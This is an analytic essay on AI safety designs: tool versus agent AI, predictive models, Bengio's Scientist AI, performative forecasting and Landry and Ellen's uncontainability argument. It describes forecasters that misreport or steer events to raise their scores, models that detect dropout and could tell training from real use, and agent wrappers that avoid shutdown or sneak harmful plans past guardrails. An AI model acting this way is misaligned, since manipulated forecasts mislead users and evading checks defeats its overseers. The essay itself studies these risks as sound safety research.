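Holden Karnofsky, a cofounder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a similar suggestion in 2012 while criticising the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His example was Google Maps, which plans a route but leaves the driving to the user. An advanced *tool AI* could likewise calculate which action would best achieve some result, then show the user that action, its likely side effects and the next-best options. Karnofsky thought the institute had neglected this option.

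Karnofsky's tool does more than predict, because it ranks actions by how well they serve a target. A programmer could turn it into an agent by adding a single instruction to carry out the top-ranked action. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen argued that owners and customers would have strong reasons to want that instruction added. Waiting for a person to approve every step slows the system down, and a trading firm can't stop to read each recommendation if its rivals' software buys and sells in milliseconds. Gwern also expected agents to be more capable than tools.

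The economic half of that argument has held up well. Companies turned text-prediction models into agents as soon as they could. This is evidence about what people will build, but it doesn't show that a tool would be dangerous if no one turned it into an agent.

In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Evan Hubinger and colleagues point out that a model with no goals could still produce dangerous text. They assume that a language model roughly predicts the text that would turn up in its data, and ask how to get useful work out of one. A user might supply the title page of a brilliant paper on AI safety, dated some years ahead, and let the model predict the rest. To predict it accurately, the model has to infer who wrote the paper. If it predicts that AI systems will be writing much of the best research by then, and that some of those systems will be untrustworthy, the most accurate continuation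 may be what an untrustworthy system would write.

Asking a predictive model for better work increases the risk that it will imitate an AI author, because a paper beyond any human's ability is more likely to have come from a machine. Hubinger and colleagues looked for prompts that would make a human author more likely, such as ones describing a world where AI progress had stalled. They also worried that publishing a prediction can make it come true.

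### Explaining what people write instead of imitating it

The 2025 design combines a *world model*, which generates theories that could explain the data, with an *inference machine*, which uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Suppose hospital records show fewer strokes among patients who took a drug. The drug may have prevented them, or doctors may have given it mostly to healthier people. If the machine gives the first theory a probability of 0.7, and a new patient's risk would be 2% under that theory and 5% under the other, it should answer 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 5% = 2.9%. The design follows Solomonoff's method of weighing every hypothesis, but uses neural networks to approximate the sum because it can't be computed in full.

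More computing power should bring the Scientist AI's answers closer to the single correct set of probabilities that follows from the data and the starting assumptions. Bengio and colleagues contrast this with current systems, which have sometimes become more prone to deception as developers trained them with more computing power.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a later and more mathematical account, explains how the system would learn from human writing without copying it. Software would first convert each source into a statement that is true or false, a step Bengio and colleagues call *contextualization*. If the Flat Earth Society has written that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, the statement records only that the society wrote this. The system has to explain why the society wrote it, and can give the claim itself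 a negligible probability. Similarly, if a character in a novel begs not to be killed, an ordinary language model learns to produce such pleas, while the Scientist AI is meant to treat them as evidence about people.

Nearly everything people write about politics, business or one another would enter the data as a claim, so the system would have few plain facts to learn from in those fields. Whenever a record reports a claim, training must therefore include its truth among the possible explanations for the record. A user can then ask how probable the claim is, instead of asking for the text of a paper about it.

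This partly answers the problem that Hubinger and colleagues found, because the probability that a theorem is true doesn't depend on who might have written it down. It works only if the system learns to treat "X is true" as a claim about X rather than about what a reliable author would say of X. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect the system to learn this. For example, one fact about a chemical compound can explain what many authors in many languages wrote about it. But they class this expectation as an assumption that engineers would need to test.

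The predictor also has no *persistent state*, meaning that its answer depends only on the current question. A plan that unfolds over many answers would be hard to follow without a memory. However, other software around the predictor may keep a history and include it in the next question.

In 2025 the group envisioned using such a system to help scientists, check the actions that AI agents propose, and help researchers build even smarter AI more safely.

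### When a forecast changes the event

Proper scoring rules reward honesty provided the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces an explicit statement of that condition to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy and notes that most later work has also assumed it. Many useful forecasts do affect the outcome. A prediction that a bank will fail can start a run on it, and an election forecast can change who votes.

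Suppose people are more willing to join a fundraising campaign if it looks likely to succeed. If a newspaper publishes an AI's forecast that the campaign will reach its target with probability p, the actual probability becomes 0.2 + 0.6p. The forecast is *self-consistent* if it is still correct after publication, which requires p = 0.2 + 0.6p. The only solution is p = 0.5.

| Published forecast | Chance of success after publication | Expected logarithmic score (higher is better) | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
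|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 0.302 | −0.665 | 0.23 |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | −0.693 | 0.25 |
| 0.70 | 0.620 | −0.679 | 0.24 |
| 0.83 | 0.698 | −0.665 | 0.23 |
| 0.95 | 0.770 | −0.729 | 0.21 |
| 1.00 | 0.800 | −∞ | 0.20 |

A forecast of 0.83 gets a better expected logarithmic score than the honest forecast, even though the campaign's chance of success after that forecast is only 0.698. Moving the campaign away from an even chance makes the result easier to predict, which raises the best possible expected score to −0.613. Overstating the chance as 0.83 then lowers the score by 0.053, to −0.665, which is still 0.028 better than the honest forecast's score.

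The AI in this example has no preference about whether the campaign succeeds. A forecast of 0.17 gets exactly the same score as a forecast of 0.83, and the lower forecast hurts the campaign about as much as the higher one helps it. A system that maximised its score would therefore misreport and change the world with no goal beyond the score. Its misreports would be larger under the Brier score, where it would forecast certain success when the chance was 0.8, or certain failure when the chance was 0.2.

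Weaker influence helps in this symmetrical case. If the 0.6 were below 0.5 and the self-consistent forecast were still an even chance, the honest forecast would earn the best score under both rules. But weaker influence doesn't always help in cases without this symmetry. Suppose the chance of success is 0.14 + 0.3p, so that the honest forecast is 0.2 and scores −0.500. A forecast of 0.11 lowers the campaign's chance of success to 17% and scores about −0.478. The system still scores better by understating the campaign's chance of success, even though its influence is half as strong as before.

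Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, proved that this problem is general. For every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations where only one forecast is self-consistent but another scores better. If the way forecasts affect events varies smoothly and at random, then with probability 1 no forecast short of certainty is both self-consistent and best-scoring.

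For questions with two possible answers, a grader who knows a limit on the forecast's influence can design a scoring rule that makes the error as small as desired, but the rule's incentives will be very uneven. The penalty for the same small misreport might have to be vastly larger when the true probability is near two-thirds than when it is near one-half, and an AI trained on such a rule could become careless in the range where penalties are small. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also presents a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate, in a model of two-answer questions that includes audits.

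Oesterheld and colleagues proved that with three or more possible answers, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small, and that when influence is weak, the error shrinks no faster than the influence does. They also simulated 948 randomly generated cases with five possible outcomes, using a rule equivalent to the Brier score. The Euclidean distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.10. These were toy models with simple, linear effects, so the figure is only a rough guide to how large the errors might be in practice.

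### Correct forecasts can steer too

A self-consistent forecast is reliable, but it can still do harm. In one example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent and honest, and 10% and 90% get the same excellent logarithmic score. The AI could therefore publish 90%, which would probably ruin the bank, without lying or lowering its score.

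Bengio and colleagues give an example of how an AI could use its forecasts to steer events over a long period. A number goes up or down by 1 each turn. The chance that it goes up equals whatever the AI forecasts, as long as the forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4, so every forecast in that range is correct. An AI with the goal of bringing the number to 10 could forecast 3/4 whenever the number was below 10 and 1/4 whenever it was above. Starting from 0, the number would reach 10 in 20 turns on average. An auditor who compared the forecasts with the results would find them calibrated.

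The predictive definition of AGI measures only whether forecasts turn out to be right, and a forecaster can be right while steering events. When several different forecasts would each come true if made, whether the forecaster is steering depends on how it came to choose among them.

### Training that gives no credit for influence

The remedy is to train the predictor so that influencing events does not improve its score. In the fundraising example, 0.83 scores best only because the grader gives the AI credit for making the campaign more predictable. If the grader instead holds the chance of success fixed when comparing forecasts, the best-scoring forecast is that chance itself, as in the ordinary case.

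Oesterheld and colleagues show that repeated training of this kind can lead to honest forecasts. If the AI first publishes 0.83, the chance of success becomes 0.698. Its developers train it on that result, so it next publishes 0.698, and the chance becomes 0.619. After ten rounds, the forecast is within about 0.002 of 0.5. In the bank example, the same process moves the forecast to 10% from any starting point below 60%, and to 90% from any starting point above. The starting point therefore determines the bank's chances, even though no preference is involved.

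Bengio and colleagues have suggested two ways to handle forecasts that influence what they predict. One, from a 2025 paper, is for the AI to predict what would happen in an imagined world where it doesn't exist or has no effect. That removes any reason to manipulate, but the forecast describes the imagined world rather than the real one. If the campaign would have a 40% chance of succeeding with no forecast, the AI predicts 40%, even if publishing that forecast raises the chance to 44%.

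In the 2026 version, the predictor answers questions of the form "if the newspaper published 0.7, how likely would success be?" Separate software, the *scaffold*, uses the answers to find a self-consistent forecast to publish. If there are several, it chooses between them by explicit rules that people can audit, and may prefer the one with the lowest predicted harm. For the bank, that presumably means 10%. This seems sensible, but the scaffold's choice of forecast now influences what happens, and somebody still has to decide which outcome counts as harmful.

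The 2026 paper's main requirement is that training be *consequence-invariant*, meaning that it must not reward, penalise or select a predictor because of what its published answers would cause. Developers must fix the training data beforehand. They may add the results of published forecasts to a later version's data as ordinary records, but they can't use those results to grade the version that made the forecasts.

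That rules out much normal practice, including reinforcement learning from users' approval and any reinforcement learning that rewards a model for its outputs' effects on the world, which is how companies turn models into agents. It also rules out keeping whichever version forecasts best in live use, although that seems harmless. Suppose a company tries two versions on campaigns like the one above, and one publishes 0.5 while the other publishes 0.83. The second will score better by an average of 0.028 per question, so over enough questions the company will keep it and unintentionally select for manipulation. Public forecasting contests also rank AI systems by live accuracy. The systems' forecasts probably have little effect on wars or oil prices so far, but the effect will grow if more people act on them.

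If the system learns to search the web or run programs, training must judge those actions only by whether they improve the prediction. Bengio and colleagues would also not start from an existing language model, which has already learned to imitate people, although they think experiments that start from one could be informative. Whoever assembles the data and starting assumptions must not choose them to steer people towards some outcome, even if the conclusions the system draws from them are honest.

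Bengio and colleagues also state the requirement mathematically. If a swap of possible futures leaves the past unchanged and exchanges only futures the system initially considered equally likely, the training process must treat a predictor and its swapped counterpart alike. In the moving-number example, exchanging up and down is such a swap, so a predictor that is unchanged by it must pull the number towards −10 from one side as hard as towards 10 from the other. An AI that drove the number to 10 from every starting point would break this symmetry, but one that drove it to 0 would not, because the swap leaves 0 unchanged.

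The paper acknowledges that limit, which matters outside toy examples. A bank run and a quiet week at the bank lead to very different futures, and it is hard to see how to swap them while keeping everything else coherent. Where no such swap exists, the condition rules nothing out. The simpler rule about what developers may reward still applies there, so it probably matters more in practice.

### How likely is a dangerous predictor?

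Training that never rewards influence could still produce a manipulative predictor by accident. The central theorem of the 2026 paper puts an upper limit on the chance of this. The predictor's developers first name a harm, such as the system escaping human oversight. During use, a *guardrail* uses the predictor to estimate how much each answer would raise the probability of that harm compared with giving no answer, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. A predictor counts as dangerous if, even with the guardrail in place, it would raise the probability of the harm by more than a set amount over its whole period of use.

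The theorem then sorts all possible predictors by how well they fit the training objective. At each level of fit, some fraction of them is dangerous before training begins. Let R be the largest such fraction, and let C be the most by which training multiplies the fraction at any level. At every stage of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training makes such predictors at most a thousand times more common, the chance that training produces a dangerous one is at most one in a million.

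The proof is short, and the argument depends on whether C and R are small. To argue that R is tiny, Bengio and colleagues imagine a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users, sending each of them 100 messages that the guardrail should have blocked. For this to happen, the guardrail must misjudge all 10,000 messages. If 1% of predictors would make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that would make them all is 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

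That figure depends almost entirely on the independence assumption. A predictor that had never learned to recognise a user's slowly growing dependence could misjudge all 10,000 messages for that one reason. If 1% of predictors had this gap, R would be at least 1%. Bengio and colleagues call their figure illustrative and say the theorem doesn't assume independence, but they accept that nobody can calculate R or C directly in practice. Testers could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors with similar scores on the training objective, but finding none would not confirm the claim.

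For C, the argument is that training which never rewards consequences gives dangerous predictors no advantage. This is the strongest part of the case, and it is a good reason to expect that training won't systematically favour such predictors. Training could still favour them by accident if a feature it rewards happens to go along with danger, and Bengio and colleagues suggest testing for such links.

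Even if both numbers are tiny, the theorem covers only a narrow kind of failure. It measures danger by the probabilities that follow from the training data, so it misses hazards that the data don't reveal. It also excludes honest mistakes, deliberate misuse and interactions between several predictors. Nor does it fully guarantee that the system reports everything it has learned, since some of that may never appear in words.

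### What LawZero has published and built

Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal-based nonprofit, in June 2025 to develop the Scientist AI. LawZero's most substantial publication since then is its safety argument of July 2026. The announcement of that argument, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes the chance of training a dangerous system as extremely small "under clearly stated conditions". This is a fair description of the theorem, but nobody has shown that the conditions hold for a real system.

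A shorter overview, LawZero's *The Scientist AI*, divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and *affordances*, or opportunities to act. The plan is to pursue intelligence while limiting the other two. The overview also describes the system as a generator that proposes ideas and a neutral estimator that judges them, so that the generator doesn't have to be trustworthy.

In one experiment on existing language models, LawZero's researchers disturbed a model's internal signals while it processed one sentence, then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. Models from three families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, all easily identified the sentence, often without error. One kind of disturbance was *dropout*, which silences some of the signals at random and which developers have used during training. A model that can detect dropout might be able to distinguish training from real use.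 That would be a problem for any safety method that relies on observing a system's behavior in training, and it is one reason to prefer an AI with no motive to behave differently between the two.

The Scientist AI itself is at a much earlier stage. The 2026 paper lists what contextualization has to achieve but gives no finished procedure, and it leaves experiments on several of its main assumptions to future work. Later that July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker Nvidia had donated computing resources, and called them essential for training and evaluating core components at scale. A CBS News interview from after the AI company Anthropic went public, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, still described trustworthy AI as something LawZero was striving to develop. So there is no evidence yet of how well a full system would forecast, or of how much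 accuracy developers would lose by following its rules.

### Turning the predictor into an agent

Suppose the project succeeds completely, and LawZero has a superhuman predictor with no goals. Someone with access to it could write a short program that does the following:

1. Generate ten thousand possible plans.
2. Ask the predictor how likely each plan is to make a certain company the richest in the world.
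3. Carry out the first step of the plan with the highest probability.
4. Add the result to the description of the situation, and start again.

The whole system is an agent, perhaps a very capable one. It has the structure of AIXI, with the predictor in place of M and a few lines of ordinary code that set the goal and choose the plan. The predictor needs no retraining and answers every question honestly. Its lack of memory doesn't prevent the system from acting as an agent, because the program keeps the records. If gathering computers and avoiding shutdown would make the company richer, plans that include those steps will tend to rank highest.

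Bengio and colleagues say that a system built on their predictor may be an agent even if the predictor is not, and that their guarantee doesn't cover such systems. They think these systems would still have one advantage over current AI, because the goal is written in code that an auditor can read instead of being spread through billions of learned numbers. They also answer the objection that a useful AI must run experiments and use tools by saying that people or audited software can do the acting. Yudkowsky and Soares make this objection when they say that superhuman prediction requires steering.

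Readable goals are an improvement, but an auditor who reads "make this company the richest" can't tell what the ten-thousandth plan involves. The design relies on the guardrail to check each plan, and a planning program sends it far more requests than a person asking occasional questions. If the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in a thousand, and its errors are independent, a program that submits a thousand harmful plans has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. The chance could be higher if the program learned from its rejections.

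The guardrail also judges each action separately, and Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of acceptable actions might have an unacceptable result. They measure risk in *log-odds*, the logarithm of the odds. Suppose a harm has a one-in-a-million chance and each action raises its log-odds by 0.01, which a guardrail might well allow. If the increases simply add, 500 actions raise the odds about 148 times, to a chance of about one in 6,700. A designer could cap the total increase, but would have to know how the risks of separate actions combine. The 2026 paper leaves that to whoever builds the system.

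*AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats the Scientist AI as one component among several. In its example, an agent proposes to install a software patch, the predictor estimates what would follow, and another layer of software compares those estimates with safety limits before allowing the installation. Other checks, at least partly independent of the predictor, supplement its estimates. This arrangement can make an agent safer, but how much safer depends on whether its operators keep the checks in place when they become expensive. Gwern raised the same question about tools.

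Bengio and colleagues make a serious case that the predictor is safe, in the sense that it doesn't choose its answers in order to bring something about. Their case rests on conditions that nobody has yet tested in a full system. Even if they are right, the safety of a world containing the predictor also depends on what people do. For that world to be safe, the predictor's owners must restrict who can ask which compounds are most lethal. Nobody with access may connect it to a dangerous goal, or steal a copy and do so elsewhere. Other companies must also stop building ordinary agents, or the predictor must be good enough at restraining them.

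The project could affect that last point in either direction. As a guardrail, a trustworthy predictor might catch harmful actions that people would miss. It might also give companies the confidence to release agents they would otherwise hold back, and one of its intended uses is to help build superintelligence. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the plan doesn't adequately address the consequences of success. That seems too harsh for the 2026 paper, which states which of those consequences it leaves out, though they remain just as likely.

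A goal-free predictor would not by itself stop an agent that someone else has built, and Bengio doesn't appear to think that inventing a safe predictor would be enough. In the CBS News interview, he also wanted companies, governments and the employees of AI labs to stop developing ever more capable systems.

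## Landry and Ellen's argument that self-sufficient machinery cannot be kept safe

People who came to distrust the Scientist AI could switch it off or stop repairing its servers. The systems theorist Forrest Landry and his collaborator Remmelt Ellen are concerned with machinery that would keep running anyway, because it makes its own power and spare parts. They argue that such machinery would eventually make the Earth uninhabitable for people, whatever goals its builders gave it, and that no method of control could prevent this. They call the process *substrate-needs convergence*, where a system's substrate is the material it is made of. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, a short statement of the theory, concludes that the only way to be safe from AGI is not to build it.

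Ellen put Landry's reasoning into plainer language in *The Control Problem*, the 2023 post whose comments contain the dispute about "the first AIs". The post compares safe AGI to a perpetual motion machine, which clever people kept trying to build until physicists showed it was impossible. Ellen proposes finding out whether safe AGI is also impossible by defining "control", "general AI" and "safe" precisely and checking whether the definitions contradict each other.

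### What the terms mean

Landry distinguishes narrow from general AI in four ways, which Ellen reproduces:

| | Narrow AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Where it senses and acts | In a single domain | In several domains |
| Can it modify its own base code? | No | Yes, inherently |
| Top-level procedure | One, well defined | Effectively arbitrary |
| Where its aims come from | Entirely from its builders | Undecidable whether entirely from its builders |

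"Undecidable" here means that nobody could settle the question, even in theory. The last row therefore makes one safety claim true by definition, because a system that worked in every domain would not be general AI in Landry's sense if its engineers could show that all its aims came from them.

*The Control Problem* redefines general AI as **self-sufficient learning machinery**, and defines each word:

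- *Self-sufficient*: the parts need no further interaction with humans, or with any living thing that shares an ancestor with humans, to operate, maintain and produce themselves.
- *Learning*: the machinery adjusts the configuration of its parts to improve outcomes that it tracks across domains.
- *Machinery*: the parts are connected and consist of hard artificial materials, which stay stable in the conditions people live in and are therefore easy to standardise.

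Machinery that depended on rubber trees wouldn't qualify as self-sufficient, because all known life is related. Ellen prefers "machinery" to "a machine" because robots can exchange parts and programs can copy themselves between computers, so there are no fixed individuals to count. A company that automated its entire chain of production and maintenance would be general AI in this sense.

By 2025 Ellen was defining AGI more loosely, as a set of artificial components, connected physically or by signals, that together sense and act autonomously over many domains. "Autonomously" still means without needing humans or other living things, but learning is no longer a separate requirement. An automated economy whose simple controllers never changed might therefore be AGI under the later definition but not the earlier one.

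System A *controls* system B if A can influence B into the states that A wants. Machinery meets the minimum standard of *safety* if its operation leaves conditions on Earth within the range humans need to survive. *Alignment*, also a minimum standard, means controlling the machinery's parts, as they change over time, well enough to guarantee a high probability that their effects won't cause human extinction. In the more common sense of the word, an aligned AI wants what people want. Machinery could have human flourishing as its goal and still fail Ellen's test by slowly poisoning people.

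The *long term* is infinite in theory, but in practice it means "decades to centuries" in the 2023 post and over a thousand years in the list of definitions where Ellen reproduces Landry's contrast.

### The argument in seven steps

With these definitions, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Self-sufficient machinery wears out and keeps learning, so it must keep making new parts and new code, and its population of parts changes.
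2. Keeping the effects of those parts safe requires a control loop. The system must detect what is happening, model it, simulate what will follow, compare that with a standard, correct any difference and start again.
3. The loop can handle only a small share of the physical effects that the parts have on their surroundings.
4. Some of the remaining effects help the parts that cause them to last or multiply, so those parts become more common.
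5. The conditions that artificial parts need are mostly different from the conditions that people need.
6. No control system could hold this process back for good, because the control required exceeds the control possible.
7. The machinery therefore gradually changes the planet to suit its parts, and humans die out.

Ellen supports the claim about limited control by listing what can go wrong at each stage of the loop. Sensors miss small or distant changes. A model has to be simpler than the world, and nobody can fully simulate code that the machinery will learn next year from inputs it hasn't received yet. Calculating a correction takes time, during which the effects spread. The losses also multiply across stages, so if each of the five stages correctly handled 90% of the dangerous effects that reached it, the whole loop would correct only 59% of them.

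Ellen uses temperature to illustrate that machines and people need different conditions. Chip production involves melting material at more than 1,400 °C, which would burn a human body. Chips also run best when very cold, but a body cooled below freezing dies as ice crystals destroy its cells. Ellen concedes that machinery can measure temperature and control it locally, and says the real concern is the innumerable other conditions its parts would need.

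That concession weakens the step. Chip factories contain furnaces and also employ people, so a part that needs lethal conditions at one stage of its manufacture doesn't need them everywhere. For the argument to work, *spreading* hostile conditions must help the parts persist. This is plausible in some cases, since drier air with less oxygen would slow corrosion. But it still needs to be shown for the conditions that matter most, and the difference between silicon and flesh isn't enough to do that.

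Ellen distinguishes two conclusions that follow from these steps. *Uncontainability* means that nobody can soundly guarantee that the chance of human extinction is below some acceptable limit. *Convergence* means that this chance approaches certainty over the long term. Uncontainable machinery could still turn out harmless, because a risk can be low without anyone being able to prove it. Ellen considers uncontainability a sufficient reason never to build AGI. That rule is defensible for a technology that might kill everyone, but the claim that humans *will* die out requires convergence.

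### Selection without a plan

Bostrom's instrumental convergence concerns agents that seek resources because they work out that resources would help them achieve their goals. In *The convergent dynamic we missed*, a post from December 2023, Ellen calls substrate-needs convergence its hidden complement. Substrate-needs convergence comes from external selection for implicit needs, rather than from optimisation inside the machinery for explicit goals.

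Suppose two versions of a program run the cooling systems in thousands of automated factories. One version happens to vent a gas that slows rust in the surrounding equipment. Factories running that version last longer and build more factories, so it spreads, even if the gas is bad for people. Neither version contains a goal of preventing rust or any representation of what the gas does.

Ellen's own analogy is *Toxoplasma*, a single-celled parasite that makes infected rats attracted to the smell of cat urine instead of afraid of it. A cat then eats the rat, and the parasite continues its life cycle in the cat. The rat is much more capable than the parasite, but that doesn't protect it. Ellen adds that the analogy understates the danger to people, because parts that helped the machinery grow would benefit their host, like healthy gut bacteria. A safety system that removed them would be like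 a faulty immune system, so Ellen expects selection to eliminate the safety system.

If Landry and Ellen are right, giving a machine good goals is not enough. Will Petillo's *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* (2024) reconstructs their argument as eight premises and a conclusion. It lists four requirements of the usual approach to alignment: developers must know how to instil goals, know how to choose goals acceptable to themselves, choose goals acceptable to humanity as a whole, and make sure that people use the safe systems instead of unsafe ones. Petillo adds a fifth, that systems which start out safe must remain safe at scale and over the long term.

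### How much control is enough?

Petillo aims only to show that the argument is plausible, and explicitly leaves one premise unproved. This premise, the sixth step in the list above, is that preserving a superintelligence's values would take more control than any system could have. A commenter called it the main crux, and Ellen agreed. When another commenter asked for a link to the proof, Ellen replied that the reasoning uses an unfamiliar formal language and that readers need to understand the outline of the argument before the formal version can help them.

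The informal case for the premise is what Ellen calls a "fundamental inequality". Selection acts on every physical effect of a part, whereas control acts only on effects the machinery can sense, compute and correct. Petillo adds that small errors sometimes cancel out, as the random movements of gas molecules do when they produce a steady pressure, and sometimes grow, as in predictions of three bodies orbiting one another. If the world is more like the second case, the machinery's predictions of its own effects will fail.

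But control can work without reaching every effect, as long as it removes harmful parts faster than they spread. Suppose a harmful kind of part multiplies 1% faster per generation than the ordinary kind and starts as one part in a million. If nothing interferes, it will make up half the population after about 1,390 generations, or 116 years at one generation a month, which fits Ellen's "decades to centuries".

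Now suppose that inspection robots find and destroy 2% of the harmful parts in each generation. The harmful kind now shrinks by about 1% a generation. Even if one in every million ordinary parts turns harmful each generation, the harmful kind levels off at about one part in ten thousand, so the inspectors can limit it without complete control.

Ellen makes the good point in reply that inspection is itself a form of selection. Destroying the harmful parts that the robots can detect leaves more room for those they can't, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. If one kind escapes detection completely, it takes over as soon as it would have without inspection.

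However, if machine parts were making the whole planet uninhabitable, their combined effect would be easy to measure, even if each part's contribution were too small to notice. A control system could detect falling oxygen levels without tracing every molecule, and it could respond by shutting down whole classes of suspect equipment. This would work better against slow changes than sudden ones, and it would fail if selection had already weakened the monitoring system, as Ellen expects. Whether selection weakens the monitoring first depends on how often new variants appear, how much they gain and how quickly the system can respond.

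*The Control Problem* doesn't estimate those rates, but it reports Landry's estimate that selection among the parts would cause extinction across the whole ecosystem in less than 500 years. The reasons are that machines could reuse existing programs and factories, copy code exactly, and reproduce hardware in days to months, and that they would have to change the Earth a great deal to suit themselves. These are reasons to expect machines to evolve much faster than animals, but the post shows no calculation that leads to 500 years.

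### Could design or culture resist the pressure?

The critic in the comments on *The Control Problem* accepts that machines' physical needs would create real pressure to exploit the Earth, but doubts that the machines would have to act on it. The critic points out that people in India could use cows for meat, but the Hindu majority has never accepted this, and suggests that a machine civilisation might likewise maintain a taboo on exploiting the Earth.

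Ellen answers that Hinduism is only about 4,000 years old, while human evolution takes place over millions of years. This is consistent with an estimate of 500 years for machines if evolution depends on the number of generations rather than the number of years. Four thousand years is about 160 human generations, and machinery that replaced its parts every month would go through 160 generations in about 13 years.

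Ellen also argues that people and cows need almost the same environment, and that a person who eats beef stops growing at adult size, whereas machinery could keep expanding. Finally, restraint would have to hold across virtually the whole machine population, because any group that abandoned it could multiply. Ellen applies the same reasoning to the suggestion that machines could move to other planets. Some might leave, but others would stay, just as the members of an invasive species in Australia would not all move to another island.

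The point about defectors is the most serious of these, but it holds only if the restrained majority can't stop them. A taboo that nobody enforced would probably fail over enough generations, but if the majority enforced it by dismantling defectors, it would work like the inspection robots and succeed or fail for the same reasons.

The critic also objects that Ellen's considerations show, at best, that control is unsolvable in practice, not that it is logically impossible. Whether an intelligent system can manage its own evolution seems to depend on the system and its world, and it would be easy to describe toy worlds where it can, such as the one with the inspection robots. A proof of impossibility therefore needs a premise about our world that is false in those toy worlds.

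Ellen's inequality is meant to be that premise. Ellen also says that anyone who disputes it must first show that evolutionary selection is simple enough for the machinery to model and correct. It may be wise to put the burden of proof on people who want to build something so dangerous. But if they can't meet it, nobody knows whether control would work, which falls well short of proof that it wouldn't. Ellen does say that practical unsolvability would be enough to justify restricting AI development, a more modest version of the argument that is easier to defend.

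### Could a sound first system secure its successors?

A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *The control problem* proposed a different solution, in which people build one AI that shares their values and is more powerful than any rival. This AI would foresee that selection among its parts could kill everyone, and would choose designs that prevent this. Before doing anything else, it could design a successor with error-correcting codes good enough to keep its goals intact until the end of the universe.

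Error-correcting codes are very effective at preserving data. If a computer stores three copies of a bit, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, and uses the majority value, the chance of an error falls to about three in a million. More copies reduce it further. Copying errors, which are one source of variation, can therefore be almost eliminated.

In a long reply, Ellen accuses the reader of giving such codes "a magical quality". A code can preserve a program perfectly, but we can't use it to tell whether the program will do harm in new surroundings. Learning machinery also changes its own code by design, and at each higher level of organisation it becomes harder to say what would count as an error. Ellen argues that monitoring is limited too, because it takes many pieces of code to track the local effects of one piece, those monitors have side effects of their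 own, and a harmful effect can spread while the check is still running.

This answers the claim about codes well, but it is less convincing against the broader proposal, because the first AI could also limit what its successors learn, test new code in isolation before copying it, or periodically restore everything from an old, well-tested version. Each precaution would make the machinery less adaptable. Ellen holds that machinery has to keep adapting to survive without people, so the broader proposal depends on whether the machinery could survive with these precautions.

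A related objection in the comments on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* is that building such protections takes intelligence, so a superintelligence should find control easier than people do. Ellen thinks it would find control harder, because more intelligence requires more components, and the number of possible interactions between them and their surroundings grows at least exponentially. The number of possible interactions may grow that fast, but engineers design systems so that most of them never matter. A modern chip has billions of transistors and works because its designers keep nearly all of them from disturbing one another. Learned code is usually much less orderly than a chip, so Ellen's concern remains, but counting possible interactions doesn't show how many will cause trouble.

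Under the 2023 post, another commenter wanted to leave the safety of later AI systems to an earlier, well-aligned one, arguing that people are less capable and would do worse. Ellen rightly replied that this changes the subject, because the AI could do better than people and still might not do well enough.

### What infinite time does to a risk

One of Petillo's commenters suspected that the argument relies on infinite time, in which everything possible happens. Petillo denied this, but the definitions do refer to infinite time, and the choice of period matters a great deal. If machinery had a constant one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction each year, the total chance would be about 0.05% over 500 years and 0.1% over a thousand, but it would approach 100% over infinite time. So a proof about infinite time could be correct and still have almost no bearing on the next thousand years.

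Infinite time doesn't guarantee disaster either. If the risk were 1% in the first century and halved in every century after that, the total would never exceed 2%. Convergence is true only if the risk doesn't fall too quickly. Ellen thinks selection would make the risk rise instead, but that again depends on selection being stronger than control.

### Attempts at a formal proof

*Formalize the hashiness model of AGI uncontainability*, a call for collaborators on a project led by Ellen, acknowledges that no one had yet written a proof of uncontainability in mathematical notation. Landry had formalised his reasoning, but in computer programs and a specialised analytic language that other researchers could not easily check. The project aimed to put it into ordinary mathematics with help from the researcher Anders Sandberg, who needed eight hours of conversation to understand the model clearly.

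Sandberg's toy model uses functions that turn one string of bits into another. Some of the functions stand for the AGI and some for the system meant to align it. They vary in *circuit complexity*, roughly the number of basic logical operations needed to compute them, and in *hashiness*, how thoroughly they mix their inputs. Changing one input bit of a very hashy function scrambles the whole output. If only one output in a million is safe, the controller of such a function can only guess at inputs, and will need about a million tries on average. If the function just adds two numbers, the controller can calculate which inputs give a safe result.

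A theorem of this kind could show how quickly control becomes harder as hashiness increases. To apply it to the Earth, someone would also have to measure how hashy the relevant parts of the world are, which is another form of Petillo's question about gases and orbiting bodies. People can build bridges and eradicate smallpox, which suggests that large parts of the world are not very hashy. The project also left convergence on extinction for later work, so a proof of uncontainability would not have shown that humans must die out.

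Horizon Omega's *Limits to Control Workshop* continued this line of research with Thibaud Veron's toy models of control and a talk by Sandberg on the theoretical limits, subtitled "Do any of them actually tell us anything?" The answer depends partly on what "control" means. Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* argues that complete control of AGI is unattainable, but defines complete control as full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements. Blind people trust guide dogs in traffic even though nobody can fully predict a guide dog. Machinery could likewise be unpredictable in harmless ways while the Earth stayed habitable, so Haider could be right even if Ellen is wrong.

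### Is alignment "solvable in principle"?

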